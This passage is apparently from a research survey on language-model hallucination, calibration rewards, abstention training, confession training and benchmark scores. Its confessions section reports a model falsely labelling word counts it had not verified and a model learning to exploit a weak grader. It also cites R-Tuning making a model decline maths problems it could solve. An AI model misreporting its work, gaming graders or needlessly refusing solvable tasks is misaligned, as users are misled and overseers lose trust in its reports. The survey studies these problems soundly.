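With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only to 0.34, so the new reward accounted for most of the improvement.

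The method clearly changed the model's stated judgement and left its candidate answers about as good as before. On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence after ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. With the new reward, the AUROC of stated confidence reached 0.69, so on this dataset the training may mostly have taught the model to report doubts that its token probabilities already reflected.

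On six other sets of questions, the trained model's stated confidence scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's token probabilities, so the training may have improved the judgement itself there. The calibration error was still 0.21, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

This reward gives the model a reason to answer every question, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model gives its confidence as 10%. Training with it therefore does not teach the model to abstain, and a person or program has to decide which answers are too doubtful to use.

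### Training a model to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. For comparison, they trained a second version with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

During training, the model samples several responses to the same question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. If one response is false and another is "I don't know", the comparison reward gives both −1, so training favours neither over the other. The three-level reward gives the abstention a higher score than the false answer. If the group also contains a correct answer, that scores higher still, which encourages the model to answer when it can.

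The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The percentage of questions declined is 100 minus the percentages answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | No | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right or not right | No | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
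| Right, declined or wrong | No | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| None beyond the original | Yes | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or not right | Yes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Right, declined or wrong | Yes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, the comparison reward eliminated abstention, raising right answers by 2.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 12.7. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by 28.2 points and right answers by only 1.4. If the original model had declined the same number of additional questions at random, about 26% of its responses would have been right and 29% wrong. The model trained with the three-level reward was therefore selecting doubtful answers to withhold.

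That selectivity probably drew on information the model already had. Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to each question from the original model, before training, and took the most common one. With more samples, the model made fewer errors, gave more right answers and declined more often. The spread of its responses already indicated some of its doubtful answers, although training may also have improved its judgement.

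Another experiment changed only the reward for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so with a reward of *r* for abstaining, answering is the better choice only when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With documents, the three models declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions, answered 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% incorrectly, and answered the rest correctly.

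Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers lost were right, as expected if the model was withholding answers with a 50 to 75% chance of being right. The step from 25% to 50% fits this explanation less well, because only about 13% of the answers it removed were right. These are three separate training runs, so their candidate answers may differ too. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that training can change how readily a model answers, and that this change affects right and wrong answers differently.

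Training sometimes changed the candidate answers as well. On questions comparing two named things, with documents available, right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so more frequent abstention can't explain most of the improvement.

Abstention training can make a model decline problems it could previously solve, as happened with an older approach, R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and used "I don't know" as the correct response if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and on the ordinary answers to the other questions. On school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the model declined 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right for the original model. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, so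 abstention training doesn't have to make a model decline many problems it can solve.

### Confessions after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether the answer did it, and reports any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

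One example is close to the case where a model registers a doubt and answers anyway. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it would approximate. But the letter still had "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though the model had counted the words. In its confession, the model reported that the letter did not meet the requirement. The doubt appears in the reasoning before the false labels appear in the letter, but OpenAI chose this example to explain the method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

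In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which scored higher but became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate over the same training. A model can apparently learn to misrepresent its work in one output and report it honestly in another if the rewards differ.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is not a hallucination rate, because the tests also covered cheating and rule-breaking. OpenAI's wording also implies that the figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to confess 44%.

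Confession training lets a model report its judgement of its answers without changing which candidate answers it generates or how willing it is to state them. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. It also reports that when models failed to confess, it was mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that has learned the wrong birth year for someone would probably not confess after stating it, because it would not recognise the error.

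### An abstention gate and the answers it refuses

Developers can also add abstention to a finished model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a separate program, or gate, that can block an answer. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1. *A* measures agreement among three responses to the question, *P* measures how similar the response stays when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the response's main words that appear in the supplied text. From these it calculates

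support deficit = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55.

The study used 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, the supplied text answered the questions. In the other four groups, the text was empty or irrelevant, contained two conflicting answers, covered the topic without giving the answer, or came with a demand for a confident reply. The right response to all 40 questions in those four groups was to abstain.

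Without either safeguard, GPT-4o answered when it should have abstained on 30% of the 50 questions. The gate lowered this to 18% and the instruction to 0%. Since the candidates and the model were the same, the instruction's result suggests that GPT-4o could already recognise missing or conflicting evidence but sometimes answered anyway. Recognising such problems was easy, however, because the model only had to inspect the text it was given.

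The instruction also made GPT-4o refuse one of the ten questions it could have answered, so the combined system refused it too. Ten questions are too few to distinguish a true refusal rate of 2% from one of 30%. The gate on its own refused none of the ten answerable questions, but it let through seven of the ten answers based on conflicting sources. The model had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so all three scores looked good. Tan and colleagues found this weakness in measures based on agreement.

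For GPT-4o, the combined system did no better than the instruction alone and needed about 22 model calls per question. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced false answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. A second test, of 100 questions with no supplied text, counted every answer as a hallucination, including true ones, so a program that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. In that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 questions with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate.

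### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in released models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Because right and wrong answers carry equal weight, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, as in TruthRL.

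Artificial Analysis, which runs the *AA-Omniscience* test, also reports a "hallucination rate" on the test's page: wrong answers divided by all responses that are not right, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so it can be high even if the model makes few errors overall.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview is an example from early 2026. It got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. So it answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly and partly answered or declined only about 6%. Its index of 13 was still the highest of the models compared.

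When the test came out in November 2025, the best index score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Companies reached similar scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead mainly to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In a ranking made after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis put that model first with an index of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or declined on about 9%. Claude models had the three highest accuracy scores, the lowest of them 65%, so GPT-6 Astra got at most 65% right and at most about 21% wrong. It ranked above Fable 5.1 because it gave fewer wrong answers, even though it also gave fewer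 correct ones.

A low hallucination rate can also accompany little knowledge. In the same ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Many published figures give only one of these quantities. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026 the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience. Neither figure shows how the other 30% or so divides between false answers and abstentions. For a harder multilingual test, the notes give the share of wrong answers, 12.1%, which was the lowest of the models compared.

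For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. The Next Web (2026) reported hallucination rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

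OpenAI warns that its test conversations are unusually likely to produce errors, so the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The measures also don't distinguish corrected facts from omitted ones. Leaving out a wrong date reduces the error count by one, and so does giving the right date. The improvement in short responses could therefore come from better recall, better judgement or more caution.

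### What search changes

Searching the web may give a model a better candidate answer and independent evidence against a false one. TruthRL's results with documents suggest that search also changes a model's willingness to answer. For the Llama model with the three-level reward, documents raised right answers from 38.7% to 56.6% and reduced abstentions from 45.0% to 24.0%, but wrong answers also rose, from 16.3% to 19.4%.

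The effect was larger in Qwen2.5-7B with the same reward. With documents, right answers doubled, from 24.9% to 50.4%, and so did wrong ones, from 8.7% to 17.3%. About 26% of the answers it gave were wrong both with and without documents, so the documents let it answer many more questions about as reliably. Counting only right or only wrong answers would therefore either hide the additional errors or make retrieval look harmful to this model.

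Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when search fails. OpenAI tested a related situation by giving models tasks that normally require search when the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The missing tool should have been an obvious reason for doubt in both models, so the difference may reflect their tendency to disclose the problem more than their ability to detect it.

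### One set of totals, several possible faults

Even separate counts of right, wrong and declined questions don't show which stage failed. Suppose the totals for 100 questions match Fable 5.1's, with 67 right answers, 24 wrong answers and 9 others, all treated as abstentions for simplicity. Here are three hypothetical models that would produce those totals.

One model has perfectly calibrated judgement. It is certain of 31 answers, all of them right, and 60% confident in 60 others, of which 36 are right and 24 wrong. It declines the remaining nine questions because its confidence is below 50%. Since AA-Omniscience subtracts only one point for an error, answering the 60 doubtful questions and declining the nine is the best policy. The model's candidate answers are sometimes bad, but its judgement of them is as good as its information allows.

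Another model judges its answers poorly, assigning full confidence to all 91, including the 24 wrong ones. A third has an internal signal that accurately separates its 31 safe answers from its 60 doubtful ones, but the signal does not affect whether it answers. It declines the other nine questions because of some cruder cue, such as an unfamiliar name, which could work like the default refusal in Haiku.

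An experimenter could distinguish the calibrated model from the other two by asking the questions again with a stated threshold of 75%. The calibrated model would withhold its 60 doubtful answers and give the other 31, all correct. The other two would give the same 91 answers as before. To tell those two apart, the experimenter would need another measurement, such as probing their internal activity or asking how confident they are in each answer.
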